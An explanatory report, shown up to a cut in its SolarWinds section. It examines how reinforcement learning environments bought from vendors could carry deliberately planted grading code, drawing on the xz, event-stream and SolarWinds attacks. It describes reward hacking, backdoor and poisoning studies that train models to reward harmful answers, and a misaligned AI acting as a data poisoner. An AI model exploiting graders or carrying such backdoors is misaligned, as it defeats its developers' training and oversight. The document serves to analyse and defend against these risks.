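# What the xz, SolarWinds and LiteLLM compromises teach about reinforcement learning environments bought from vendors

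## How an environment gets from a vendor into a training run

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a program or a second model scores the result, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI labs train their leading models this way on coding, office work and a growing range of other jobs, and they buy some of the training material from outside companies.

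A lab that buys reinforcement learning environments risks a supply-chain compromise, an attack that reaches its target through something obtained from a trusted supplier. Well-documented examples in ordinary software include the compromises of xz, a compression tool common on Linux systems; SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software; and LiteLLM, a library that programs use to call language models. In each case, attackers altered code that other people then installed in good faith. The environments that labs buy also contain code, and some of it determines which behaviour earns a reward.

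### A coding task from the inside

A lab buys an environment, which is the package in which a model trains, including its tools, files, simulated software and tasks. Each task consists of a prompt and a grader, which is the code, set of tests or judging model that scores an attempt. An attempt is one complete try at the task (research papers call it a rollout or a trajectory), and the reward is the score that training uses. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people at environment startups and AI labs for the research organisation Epoch AI in early 2026, note that some people use "environment" to mean a single container with one task, while others mean a whole collection.

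Suppose a Python library for handling dates wrongly rejects 29 February in leap years, so the library's test for that date fails. The model's task, given in the prompt, is to repair the library. The model can open files, edit them and run commands, and when it stops, the grader runs the tests. If the leap-year test now passes and the other tests still pass, the attempt gets a reward of 1. Otherwise it gets 0.

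All of this usually comes as a container, a package that holds the library and the operating-system files and programs it needs, so that it starts the same way on any machine. Harbor, an open framework for running such tasks, stores each task as a folder with an instruction, a recipe for building the container, a reference solution and a test script, which must write a number to a reward file. Harbor's format builds on Terminal-Bench, an earlier set of tasks that kept the code for turning test output into a reward in a shared repository. Harbor moved that code into each task, so whoever writes a task now also writes its scoring rule. Harbor's documentation compares tasks to software packages, which their developers should version and maintain, and the two are similar enough that the software cases are worth studying.

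Labs' private formats may differ from Harbor's, but seanzcai's *An AI Bubble is a human data problem* describes some labs asking vendors for much the same thing: packaged containers made up mostly of tool calls, scoring rubrics and reward functions.

A grader can reward the wrong thing by accident or by design. If the repository still contains later commits, for example, the model can find the official fix and copy it. This is reward hacking, in which a model exploits an accidental flaw in the environment to get a high score without doing the task. Planted reward logic, by contrast, is grading code or task content that somebody deliberately wrote to reward behaviour the lab did not ask for. Barber and Denain's interviewees named robustness against reward hacking as their most important quality criterion, so the industry does inspect graders, but chiefly for accidental flaws.

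### From the contributor to the training run

The work starts with a contributor, a person who writes code or tasks for a vendor as an employee, contractor or volunteer. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that software engineers build the environment, while contractors from the relevant profession design tasks, write expected solutions and specify the reward signals. For code, pipelines can automate much of this. SWE-rebench, a public benchmark the paper uses to explain the process, started from 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub and ended with 21,336 tasks. The tests attached to each change serve as the grader. The person who decided what counts as a repair of the date library may therefore be a contractor, or a programmer who wrote the leap-year test years ago with no thought of AI training. At this point the author of the task controls the whole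 score. The vendor receives the task as a small folder of text files, the form in which the grader is easiest to read.

The vendor then checks the task's quality. SWE-rebench accepts a task only if at least one test fails before the reference repair, every failing test passes after it, and no test that passed before now fails. For the date library, this shows that the broken version earns nothing and the repaired version earns the point, but not what else would earn it. Vendors therefore also look for shortcuts, which one founder told Barber and Denain takes "many many iterations". They adjust the difficulty too, because a model learns nothing from a task it always or never solves. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3 per cent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Any of these rounds can lead to changes in the tests, so the vendor's reviewers and engineers may have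 written a good part of the grader by the time a task passes. They then hand on the approved version in the vendor's repository.

A build then turns those source files into an artefact, which the customer runs. In the example, the build machine follows the recipe, downloads a base operating system, Python and the packages that the date library needs, and stores the result as an image, the file from which containers start. Each of those packages is a dependency, meaning outside software that a program installs and runs as part of itself. SWE-rebench has a language model read the repository and write the installation commands. Harbor copies the test script into the container only at run time, so the image does not have to include it. But the script uses programs inside the image, and a person who alters those programs can change the score without editing the script. Whoever administers the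 build machine or publishes the packages therefore also has power over the reward. The next party receives an image with thousands of files, most of which the vendor did not write.

Delivery is easiest to observe in public projects. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, launched OpenEnv with Meta in October 2025 as a common way to publish environments. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* lists one command that builds the image, another that validates the environment's structure and a third that uploads the result to a hub or a registry (an online store for images). Anyone with the upload credentials could replace an image after reviewers have approved it. To detect the replacement, the lab would need provenance, a verifiable record of the source, build system and people that produced an artefact. *RFC008 Environment auto validation*, by zkwentz, jspisak and Darktex,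 proposes some of this for the OpenEnv hub, which has more than 4,000 environments. Two builds from the same source would have to give the same digest (a fingerprint computed from an image's contents), and each image would carry a signature and a list of its components. Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* lists automatic validation on the project's roadmap, so it is planned but not yet required for entry to the hub.

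Less is public about private deliveries. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic requires its vendors to use specific sandbox frameworks in most domains and has built a platform for dealing with vendors. They attribute this to the overhead of managing many vendors at once and do not mention security.

Once the image arrives, the lab may convert it to a format that lets a container start before the whole image has downloaded. This helps because training can require a very large number of containers at once (Kourabi and Patel cite infrastructure that runs more than 10,000). Conversion produces a new image with a new digest, which the vendor's signature doesn't cover, so the lab has to keep its own record of which converted image came from which delivery. The lab then stores the converted image in its own registry. *High-Performance Distributed RL on GKE Standard*, Google's guide for its cloud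 customers, has the user create a registry specifically for sandbox images. The lab's infrastructure engineers, and anyone using an account that can write to the registry, now control the grader. The training system receives only the task files and a reference to an image.

In the training run, the software starts many copies of the container, has the model attempt the task in each, runs the grader and collects the scores. Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* describes how to connect Harbor tasks to a trainer for GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task and favours the better ones. Researchers at the lab can still rewrite a grader or drop a task at this stage. The run produces updated model weights, the numbers that make up the model, which do not include the grader's code.

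A grader can affect training beyond the run that uses it. Barber and Denain report that labs also use successful attempts as examples for other kinds of training. Kourabi and Patel write that labs reuse purchased website replicas for future models and feed logs of earlier runs back into several training stages. If so, an altered grader would help select the training material for models that never trained against it.

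### Who sells environments, and for how much

Barber and Denain describe four groups that make environments. Specialised startups build mainly environments. Older data companies such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, now sell environments too, and have the advantage of being able to staff large projects quickly. Software companies work with labs on environments based on their own products. Labs also build environments themselves, and one founder saw "substantially more in-housing". Building in-house saves labs the vendor's margin and keeps their training priorities confidential.

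Most interviewees who gave a price put a task at $200 to $2,000, though complex software engineering tasks cost as much as $20,000 in rare cases. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. One researcher had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000, which would buy between 150 and 2,500 tasks at $200 to $2,000 each, many with their own grader. Simple website replicas cost about $20,000 each, and a faithful copy of a product like Slack can cost around $300,000. The technology news outlet The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

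Many of the sellers are small. In January 2026 Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 environment companies, almost all of them at the first stage of venture funding, with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. The market has since begun to consolidate. In July, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reported that Mercor, one of the large data companies, had bought Deeptune, a startup on their list. The number of environments has grown as well. Bugcrowd (2026), a security company, advertises hundreds of thousands of environments built from real software vulnerabilities and says that leading model developers already use them. That figure comes from a press release and not an audited count, but nobody reads graders one by one at such a scale.

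One altered software product can reach thousands of customers, so the comparison with environments depends partly on how many labs run the same one. Vendors sell environments on both exclusive and non-exclusive terms, and two founders told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much. Kourabi and Patel wrote that most of the startups they name work under exclusive contracts. But in November 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, found at least nine American data vendors selling to Chinese labs. It also cited reports that Chinese labs buy exactly the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI because those products are already proven. A second sale costs the vendor almost nothing, and an environment loses value as models improve, so vendors have an incentive to sell it widely and soon.

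The two accounts partly concern different companies. Kourabi and Patel had very small startups in mind, while ChinaTalk's examples include Mercor and Surge. Neither account gives a figure for the share of environments that goes to more than one lab. ChinaTalk's evidence is firmer for Mercor than for Surge. ChinaTalk had access to data showing that Mercor sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. For Surge, it relies on earlier reports by SemiAnalysis and Forbes, an anonymous source and what it calls possible evidence of a sale to Tencent.

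Chinese labs reportedly pay American data companies about $500 million a year. That figure covers data services in general, and no separate figure exists for environments, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk reports that Forbes got the number from two data-labelling entrepreneurs, who relied on market-size estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance. There is little doubt that the trade exists, and it may grow. Osawa, in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, reports that Mercor plans to open an Asian office in 2027 and hopes its new clients will include Chinese model developers.

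China is also developing its own vendors. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that UniPat, a company less than a year old, was in talks to raise about $300 million at a $2.5 billion valuation. The article also describes model developers that have started calculating the return on the data they buy and blacklisting suppliers that sold them messy data.

An attacker who tampers with a shared environment can reach several labs at once, possibly in rival countries. Tampering with an exclusive environment reaches only one lab, but the attacker knows which one.

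### Five places an attacker could stand

Official definitions of a supply-chain compromise differ in scope. MITRE's *Supply Chain Compromise*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, covers the manipulation of products or delivery mechanisms before the final consumer receives them. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1195 Supply Chain Compromise* adds a list of places where this can happen, including development tools, source repositories, open-source dependencies and update mechanisms. Nearly all of them have an obvious counterpart in the chain above. *Supply chain attack*, from the US standards institute NIST, is broader and covers attacks at any point in a system's life.

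Sorting attackers by their position in the environment supply chain is useful because each position gives access to different steps and leaves different people unaware of the attack.

| Position | Who makes the change | Steps within reach | Who is deceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest contributor | A person who writes tasks or code for the vendor | Writing, sometimes the quality check | Vendor and lab |
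| Dishonest vendor | The company's own management or owners | Everything up to delivery | Lab |
| Intruder in an honest vendor | An outsider with unauthorised access to the vendor's systems | Repository, build, delivery | Vendor and lab |
| Poisoned dependency | Someone who alters outside software that the environment installs | Build, and every later run of the image | Vendor and lab, along with other users of the software |
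| Insider at the lab | An employee or contractor of the lab | Conversion, storage, training run | The lab's other staff |

The contributor's position is the easiest to enter legitimately. Vendors recruit quickly, and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes applicants for this kind of work being interviewed on video by an AI avatar that assesses their expertise and reasoning. Such an interview tests skill, which an attacker may well have. One contractor told Bianet that a client sharply cut the time allowed per task while the project's workforce tripled. A researcher at a smaller lab asked Barber and Denain how to make sure contractors are "actually verified" and not simply pasting in a language model's output. However, a contributor can usually affect only the tasks they wrote, which are in a form that colleagues can read.

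A dishonest vendor could alter far more and would also control the quality check. But it would be risking its whole business if it were caught, and with a non-exclusive product it would be deceiving all its customers at once. Policy writing on vendors has mostly been about who obtains the data, which is a question of confidentiality, or preventing people from reading something without permission. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) warns that foreign investment in American data companies might give competitors access to valuable data and intellectual property. Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, argues for restrictions on sales to Chinese AI companies and says that virtually no laws currently govern those sales. An altered grader raises the separate issue of integrity, which means that nobody has changed something without permission.

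The same distinction applies to the 2026 breach at Mercor, the best-known intrusion at a vendor. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* treats it as a threat to the American lead in specialised training data. Reports of the breach describe stolen data, and none mentions altered tasks or graders. The breach shows that an outsider can get into a vendor's systems, which they would need to do before changing a grader, but it isn't evidence that anyone did change one.

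An attacker can also combine positions, for example by using a poisoned dependency to get into a vendor's systems. Knowing an attacker's position doesn't reveal their identity or motive. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, lists a foreign power, a company insider and a misaligned AI system as possible poisoners of training data, alone or together. A state could place a contributor, buy a vendor or recruit a lab employee. A model that writes tasks or grading rubrics would in effect be in the contributor's position.

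The lab insider falls outside MITRE's definition because the product has already arrived, but belongs in the comparison because the insider can change the same files without the obstacles a vendor faces. An insider might, however, replace the deployed model instead of changing those files. Forethought suspects that AI companies do not yet reliably prevent someone from swapping a deployed model for a doctored one, and expects a swap to be much easier than a sophisticated poisoning attack.

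### Whether anyone has done it

As of 4 December 2026, nobody is publicly known to have planted reward logic in an environment that a lab trained on. This is based on only four searches of news, the web and research papers that day, which found experiments but no incidents. None was specifically for sabotage by contractors or lab employees. The absence of known cases is also weaker evidence of safety than it would be for ordinary software, because outside researchers find many of the attacks on public code, and they don't have access to most commercial environments.

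The experiments concern backdoors, hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions its author chose. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) includes poisoned environments among its three threat models for AI agents, and also tests whether later training on clean tasks removes a backdoor. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) demonstrates an attack on training with automatically checkable rewards, in which a small amount of poisoned data leads training to reward harmful answers and penalise refusals. In both studies the researchers put the poisoned material in the training data themselves, so the results show what happens when a model trains on it, but not how hard it would be to get it past a vendor's reviewers and a lab's own checks.

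## The xz backdoor: years of earned trust, then code hidden in a release

The xz backdoor is one of the best-documented cases of a contributor getting harmful code past a project's reviewers. Someone using the name Jia Tan did useful work on xz for more than two years and became one of its two maintainers, the people who accept changes and publish releases. In early 2024 Tan published two versions containing a backdoor that could give its owner control of Linux servers. Tan did not need to break in, because the attacker was "legitimately authorized to publish" the software, as Feross Aboukhadijeh, founder of the security company Socket, said in Duo's *Carefully Crafted Campaign Led to XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024).

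A contractor who writes tasks for an environment vendor could be in the same position as the xz attacker, though they would earn different permissions and hide code in different places.

### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Lasse Collin designed the xz file format with others between 2005 and 2008, and in 2021 he was still maintaining the software, unpaid and largely alone. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) describe a quiet project with about ten active people in its chat channel. But Linux distributions, which assemble complete systems from separately written programs, relied heavily on xz. Przymus and Durieux suggest that both the project's low activity and this reliance made xz an attractive target.

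*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), a reconstruction from emails and recorded code changes, dates Tan's first patch to 29 October 2021. It added a settings file for text editors. More small patches followed that look harmless even in retrospect, and Collin accepted the first change under Tan's email address in February 2022. (Duo puts the first patch in April 2022, but Przymus and Durieux also found the October one.)

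The pressure on Collin began that April. An account named Jigar Kumar complained that one of Tan's patches was still waiting, although Collin had already accepted four. In May an account named Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised for being slow and mentioned that Tan might take on a bigger role. Kumar wrote in June that progress "will not happen until there is new maintainer". Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that xz was an unpaid hobby project. About two weeks later Ens expressed sympathy and then suggested that Collin hand over the project. By 29 June Collin was calling Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

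The attacker probably invented Kumar and Ens. Many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, and their owners never wrote to the xz mailing list again. Przymus and Durieux counted eight newcomers to the list during this period, six of whom were active only then, but found no direct links between the accounts.

Tan's permissions then grew step by step. Tan joined the project's GitHub organisation in October 2022, began receiving its bug reports in November and was merging changes directly by 30 December. Collin published his last release before the attack on 11 January 2023, and Tan published version 5.4.2 on 18 March. (Przymus and Durieux date Tan's first release to December 2022.)

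The early patches made Tan's name familiar. Commit access, which is permission to record changes to the code, let Tan add files to the repository without waiting for Collin. Release access mattered more, because it let Tan assemble the archive that distributions download. Tan also became the first to hear about problems, receiving both the bug reports and the findings of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that looks for bugs in open-source programs by feeding them unusual inputs. In January 2024 Tan moved the project's website to a part of GitHub that Tan controlled.

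The backdoor also needed a way to run before a program locks the tables that record where its functions are. A change submitted in June 2023 by an account in the name of Hans Jansen provided one. It let the library choose the fastest version of a function as a program starts, which made xz slightly faster. Collin reworked the change and Tan merged it. Two weeks later Tan switched the feature off in OSS-Fuzz's builds. Nobody knows whether Jansen's change was innocent, but the account returned in March 2024 to ask Debian, one of the largest distributions, to adopt the backdoored version.

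Tan's useful work lowered scrutiny partly because there was so much of it. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) credits Tan with more than 500 patches across several GitHub projects. Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, counted 690 commits by Tan in xz's repository, some of them copies of the same change on different branches. Collin's later review confirmed eight commits as malicious, all from 2024, so anyone who had checked Tan's work before then would have had good reason to trust it. A reviewer who opened one in ten of Tan's commits at random would have had only about a 57 per cent chance of finding any of the eight, and might then have seen only a binary test file.

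Przymus and Durieux found that most of Tan's work was documentation and translation, which keeps a contributor visible without inviting close reading. Tan also reviewed other people's code competently, announced releases and answered questions. These had been Collin's jobs, so each one Tan took over made Collin more dependent on Tan and probably less familiar with what was going into a release.

A suspicious maintainer would have had little evidence to act on. Przymus and Durieux point out that the possible warning signs, such as a surprising amount of time spent on the project, also describe an enthusiastic and skilled newcomer, and that too much checking may drive such a person away. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) identifies a commit from November 2021 as the first suspicious one involving Tan but, even in hindsight, leaves open whether it was related to the backdoor.

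### An archive that did not match the repository

An open-source project usually keeps its source code in a public repository, where anyone can see who changed what. Distributions often build instead from a release archive, a compressed bundle that a maintainer prepares for each version. The archive's contents normally differ from the repository's. xz uses Autoconf, a tool that generates scripts for adapting a program to each computer, and its release archives contained these generated files as well as the source, according to LWN, a Linux news site.

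Tan put half of the attack in each place. On 23 February 2024 Tan added several binary test files to the repository. They looked ordinary because developers of a compression library keep damaged files to test how it handles damaged input. According to a note that had been in the same folder since long before Tan joined, the developers had made many of the test files by hand, so there was no better source code than the files themselves. *The xz attack shell script* (2024) explains that two of Tan's files contained the attack code in compressed and encrypted form. Andres Freund, the Microsoft engineer who discovered the backdoor, reported in his public warning that no test in version 5.6.0 used them (Freund (2024), *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*).

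The test files could do nothing by themselves. To activate them, Tan added an altered copy of a standard build file to the archives for version 5.6.0, released on 24 February, and version 5.6.1, released on 9 March. The altered copy never appeared in the repository. When a distribution built xz from the archive, this file extracted a script from one of the test files and ran it. The script then extracted the backdoor from the other test file and added it to xz's compression library, liblzma.

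The script did this only when the build was for Linux on 64-bit Intel or AMD processors, used the usual GNU compiler and linker, and was producing a Debian or RPM package, the formats that most large distributions use. A programmer who compiled the same archive by hand therefore got a clean library. Freund suspected that the attacker added the packaging condition to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

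The target was sshd, the server program that accepts remote logins on most Linux machines. It doesn't use liblzma itself, but Debian, Fedora and some other distributions modify it to report to systemd, the program that starts and stops services. They do this through systemd's own library, which loads liblzma. Once inside sshd, the backdoor replaced the function that checks RSA signatures, which sshd uses when someone logs in with a cryptographic key. Ordinary users could still log in, but more slowly, which is how Freund noticed the backdoor. The holder of the attacker's private key could run commands on the server without logging in. The security group of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body, classes the case as the work of a malicious maintainer (CNCF TAG Security, *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz*).

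Someone reading the repository would have seen only some new test files. Collin, writing as Larhzu in *xz backdoor*, calls them harmless without the code that activated them. Someone comparing the release archive with the repository would have found one extra file among many legitimate ones. Such mismatches are common in other software too. *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* (2022) found 146,564 files in updates to packages on PyPI, the main index of Python software, that were missing from the corresponding repositories. Many were ordinary files, such as compiled programs and generated code. A reviewer who investigated every mismatch would have spent nearly all their time on false alarms.

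The archive carried Tan's genuine digital signature, so checking the signature would not have exposed the backdoor. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026), which applies the xz case to marketplaces for robot software, proposes requiring two of three separate parties to approve each release. The paper presents this as a design option and does not test it on a reconstruction of the attack.

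Tan's position was useful when the backdoor malfunctioned, because Tan was the person who responded to the errors. On 4 March, Valgrind, a tool that detects memory faults, began reporting errors on Red Hat's distributions at the point where the backdoor started. On 8 March Tan committed a false fix, and a day later made the real one by replacing the two test files. Tan said that the originals contained random data from one machine and that a fixed seed would make them reproducible, which would normally be an improvement. Version 5.6.1 also added a way to load further code from new test files, so Tan wouldn't need another excuse to replace the existing ones.

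Meanwhile, Tan was trying to get the new versions into distributions, emailing a Fedora developer in February and asking Ubuntu in March to take 5.6.1 from Debian. Tan may have faced a deadline, because on 29 February a developer proposed that systemd's library stop loading liblzma, which would have cut off the backdoor's route to sshd. When Freund issued his warning on 29 March, the backdoor had reached mostly pre-release versions of distributions.

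### event-stream, where the maintainer handed over control

Taking over a project can be much quicker. event-stream was a JavaScript package for processing streams of data, with more than two million downloads a week according to iTnews' *Unknown dev gets rights to popular module, adds crypto stealer*. By 2018 its author, Dominic Tarr, no longer used it. A stranger with the username right9ctrl emailed him and offered to take it over, and he agreed. In *statement on event-stream compromise*, Tarr (posting as dominictarr, 2018) wrote that sharing publishing rights with other contributors had long been common practice, and that once the work stopped being fun, "you get literally nothing from maintaining a popular package".

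Accounts differ on how much right9ctrl did to earn this. CNCF TAG Security's *The event-stream vulnerability* describes a series of meaningful contributions before the handover. *A Post-Mortem of the Malicious event-stream backdoor* (Grander and Tal, 2018) places the harmless changes after the handover. It is the more detailed account and dates the individual changes. On its timeline, the whole operation took two months, while Tan took almost 28 months to go from the first patch to the first backdoored release.

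The event-stream compromise began on 5 August 2018, when someone published a harmless package called flatmap-stream. On 9 September right9ctrl released a version of event-stream that depended on it. A week later right9ctrl removed the dependency from the newest version of event-stream, but many programs continued to use the older one. On 5 October a new version of flatmap-stream appeared with malicious code, and programs that installed the older event-stream then fetched it automatically. Anyone who inspected flatmap-stream in September would have found nothing wrong.

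The attack code resembled xz's in design. The published flatmap-stream package contained code that was missing from the innocent-looking copy on GitHub. *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018), an analysis by npm, the company that runs the package registry, traces part of that code to a file disguised as a test fixture (prepared data that a test reads). The code could decrypt itself only inside Copay, a bitcoin wallet, where it stole the private keys of accounts with more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 bitcoin cash. It had no effect on anyone else who downloaded it.

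After the handovers, Tarr no longer had publishing rights and couldn't withdraw the infected version himself. But Collin, again as Larhzu, reports that only he ever had access to xz's original website and repository server, so he had somewhere to rebuild.

Environments can change hands in a similar way. When one vendor buys another, as Mercor bought Deeptune, new people may gain control of all the acquired vendor's environments and publishing credentials at once. A programmer who moves to another project may also leave a grading library to whichever colleague volunteers. Old environments seem the most exposed, because few people want to maintain them even when labs still reuse them.

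### Who could do the same at a vendor

No vendor is publicly known to have employed a contributor like Tan, so the comparison has to rest on how vendors organise their work.

A newly hired contractor differs most from Tan, who needed years because Collin had to approve an outsider's patches and only a maintainer could add files to the release archive. At a vendor, a task's author usually controls its grader from the first assignment, so a contractor might need only a few weeks. But a contractor who wrote ten tasks in a contract for 150 to 2,500 would control only 0.4 to 7 per cent of the graders.

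Patience would extend that reach, because an author with a long record of accepted tasks may get to review colleagues' work or write the template that they copy. The author's own tasks may also attract less attention. A vendor with too few reviewers would sensibly concentrate them on new or careless authors, since an honest person's past errors help predict future ones. This reasoning fails with an attacker, who can choose to produce a spotless record, so Tan's good commits were evidence of skill but not of good faith.

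Tan's closest counterpart would be the maintainer of a shared grading library, like the one Terminal-Bench used, that many tasks rely on to turn test results into a reward. In the leap-year example, a change to the library could alter how the grader counts passes even if the test for 29 February stayed as the reviewers approved it. The change would also affect every other task that uses the library.

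This maintainer might also receive complaints about the grader. A researcher at the lab who notices a strange reward will probably report it to the vendor, and the vendor will probably ask whoever maintains the grader. The Valgrind errors reached Tan in much the same way, and Tan responded by improving the backdoor. A vendor could reduce this risk with little extra work by having someone else investigate such reports.

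An attacker at a vendor might not need to invent people like Kumar and Ens, because real clients already apply pressure, such as the cut in time per task that a contractor described to Bianet. Reviewers under that pressure have good reason to welcome a fast, reliable colleague. Looking reliable is also getting easier. Tan already seems to have used automatic translation and grammar checkers to produce small improvements steadily, and Przymus and Durieux expect language models to make this even easier. They suggest crediting automated changes to the tool that made them, so that a person can't build a reputation on them.

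A vendor has one large advantage over Collin in that it knows whom it pays. Nobody has identified the person or group behind Jia Tan, according to FOSS Force's *The XZ Backdoor Long Con Chronicled in 'Half a Second'* (2026). Colomar tried to infer Tan's location and employer from the time zones recorded in the commits, but anyone can set a computer to a different time zone, so his conclusions are speculation. A contractor has normally signed an agreement and supplied payment details. This deters people who don't want to risk their career or prosecution, and it gives investigators somewhere to start if they find something suspicious.

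This protection is limited because a contractor can let somebody else use their account, and a government could supply an attacker who has a genuine identity and qualifications. Barber and Denain heard a question about verifying contractors from a lab researcher, which suggests that not all customers take the vendors' checks for granted.

The lab is also one step further than the vendor from the people who wrote the code. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports a discussion of this problem at a meeting on government software supply chains. Participants said that users of proprietary software must trust the vendor, while users of open-source software trust the source code and the process that delivered it. In both cases, participants wanted to know who had been involved. A lab that buys environments may receive readable code, as an open-source user does, but depend on the vendor to learn who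 wrote it.

### Which files could hide a change

Reviewers had a good reason not to open xz's test files, since a person can learn very little from reading a deliberately damaged binary file. Reinforcement learning environments contain several kinds of file that reviewers may skip for similar reasons.

| File | What it affects | Why a reviewer may not open it |
|---|---|---|
| Container image | The programs that the grader runs | It contains thousands of files, most of them from other suppliers |
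| Fixture | The data that the tests read | It may be binary or very large, and strange contents can be intentional |
| Hidden tests, which the model cannot see | Which attempts pass | Running them is quicker than reading them |
| Answer table | Which outputs count as correct | Checking an entry can mean solving the task again |
| Judge prompt, the instructions for a model that scores attempts | What the judging model rewards | It looks like ordinary prose, and its effect is visible only in the scores |

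Container images are the closest parallel to the xz release archives. Reviewers read the repository, but the training run uses the image, which has so many legitimate extra files that a malicious one may go unnoticed. Reproducible builds would reduce this risk by letting a second party check that an image was built from the stated source.

Old images can also preserve a compromise after people believe it is over. According to the Wikipedia article *XZ Utils backdoor*, researchers at the security company Binarly found in August 2025 that several Debian images on Docker Hub, a public registry, still contained the backdoored xz. Debian's developers declined to remove the images and described them as historical artefacts. A vendor that built an environment on one of them would have unknowingly included the backdoor, and its reviewers would have had no reason to look for it. The danger would probably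 be small, because an attacker could use the backdoor only if the container accepted SSH logins from outside.

The other files resemble xz's less closely, and they could make an attacker's job easier. Tan's test files were useless until a separate script extracted code from them, whereas the grader already reads an answer table and gives rewards according to its contents. Suppose the grader for the date library compares the model's output with a table of 5,000 dates, each marked valid or invalid. Changing an entry changes what earns the reward, without any new code. The usual quality check is that a reference solution must pass the grader. This tests whether the table agrees with the solution, not whether the dates are marked correctly, so it offers little protection if the same person wrote both.

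A deliberately wrong entry is also easier to mistake for an accident. Once investigators had decoded xz's test files, the contents were clearly deliberate. But a wrong answer among thousands could be a typing error, and a judge prompt that rewards the wrong thing could be badly written. The file doesn't show what its author intended. A vendor that finds such an error may correct it, pay for the task and never ask whether someone made it on purpose.

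But much of an environment is easier to read than xz's attack code was. Tan hid compiled machine code among other binary files, and it would have stood out anywhere else. A reviewer can usually follow the text files of a Harbor task. A lab can also ask for those files and build the image itself. That would take the vendor's build machine out of the supply chain, but the build would still depend on the outside packages it downloads.

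The malicious script in xz did nothing outside a distribution's package build, and the malicious code in flatmap-stream did nothing outside Copay, so most people who tested the software saw it behave normally. A grader is also a program and could behave differently on different machines, so a clean result at the vendor is weak evidence of what it will do in the lab's training run.

An altered grader would still give an attacker much less precise control than Tan had. The xz backdoor was designed to respond to a single key, and Tan could test it on a private machine before releasing it. Even so, the first version caused errors that other people noticed within days. Someone who plants reward logic would be trying to influence a model through training, and could not run a comparable test without access to the lab's model and its other training data.

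## SolarWinds: code changed while the product was being built

The attackers who compromised SolarWinds had no role at the company, unlike Jia Tan, who had permission to publish xz. They broke into SolarWinds' network and altered Orion, its network-management product, during the build. The source code that the developers wrote and reviewed stayed clean, and the company unknowingly signed and distributed the altered product. In the same way, an intruder on an environment vendor's build machine could change what a grader rewards without changing any file in the vendor's repository.

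Orion lets IT staff monitor a whole network from one screen, so it connects to almost everything on that network. About 33,000 organisations used it, according to a company filing that Krebs on Security (2020) reported. In CISA's *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)* (2021), US agencies concluded that the attacker was "likely Russian in origin" and was gathering intelligence. The White House later blamed Russian intelligence, and Russia denied involvement, according to NPR's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack*.

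### From the break-in to the poisoned updates

SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* dates the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019, and Krebs on Security (2021) gives the day as 4 September. The attackers had arrived much earlier. In May 2021, SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* reported that they had used stolen credentials for at least nine months before October 2019, reading staff email and moving files that the company believes contained source code. SolarWinds still did not know how they had got in, but thought the most likely routes were an unknown flaw in an outside product, password guessing, and tricking an employee.

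The attackers began with a harmless test. Adam Meyers, who led the investigation by the security company CrowdStrike, told NPR that the first inserted code dated from 12 September 2019. It only checked whether a computer had a 32-bit or a 64-bit processor. SolarWinds then shipped test code to customers in its October release, and the tests continued through November, according to TechTarget's *SolarWinds confirms supply chain attack began in 2019*. The attackers now knew that a change made during the build would pass the company's checks and reach customers.

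They returned with a program, timestamped 20 February 2020, that CrowdStrike calls SUNSPOT. It was designed to insert a backdoor, known as SUNBURST, each time SolarWinds built Orion. SolarWinds distributed updates containing the backdoor between March and June 2020, and in June the attackers removed their code from the company's systems. The company learned of the attack on 12 December from FireEye, a security firm that had found it while investigating a breach of its own network, and the news became public the next day.

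### How SUNSPOT altered a build

SolarWinds compiled Orion with MsBuild, Microsoft's standard build program. SUNSPOT ran on the build server under a name like that of a Windows component and started whenever the server did. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* reconstructs what the malware did next.

SUNSPOT checked every second for a running copy of MsBuild. When it found one, it read that program's memory to see which project MsBuild was compiling. If the project was Orion, SUNSPOT backed up one source file from Orion's inventory feature and replaced it with a version containing the SUNBURST backdoor before the compiler read it. After MsBuild finished, SUNSPOT restored the original file and deleted the backup, so the source folder looked as it had before, even though the compiled product contained the backdoor.

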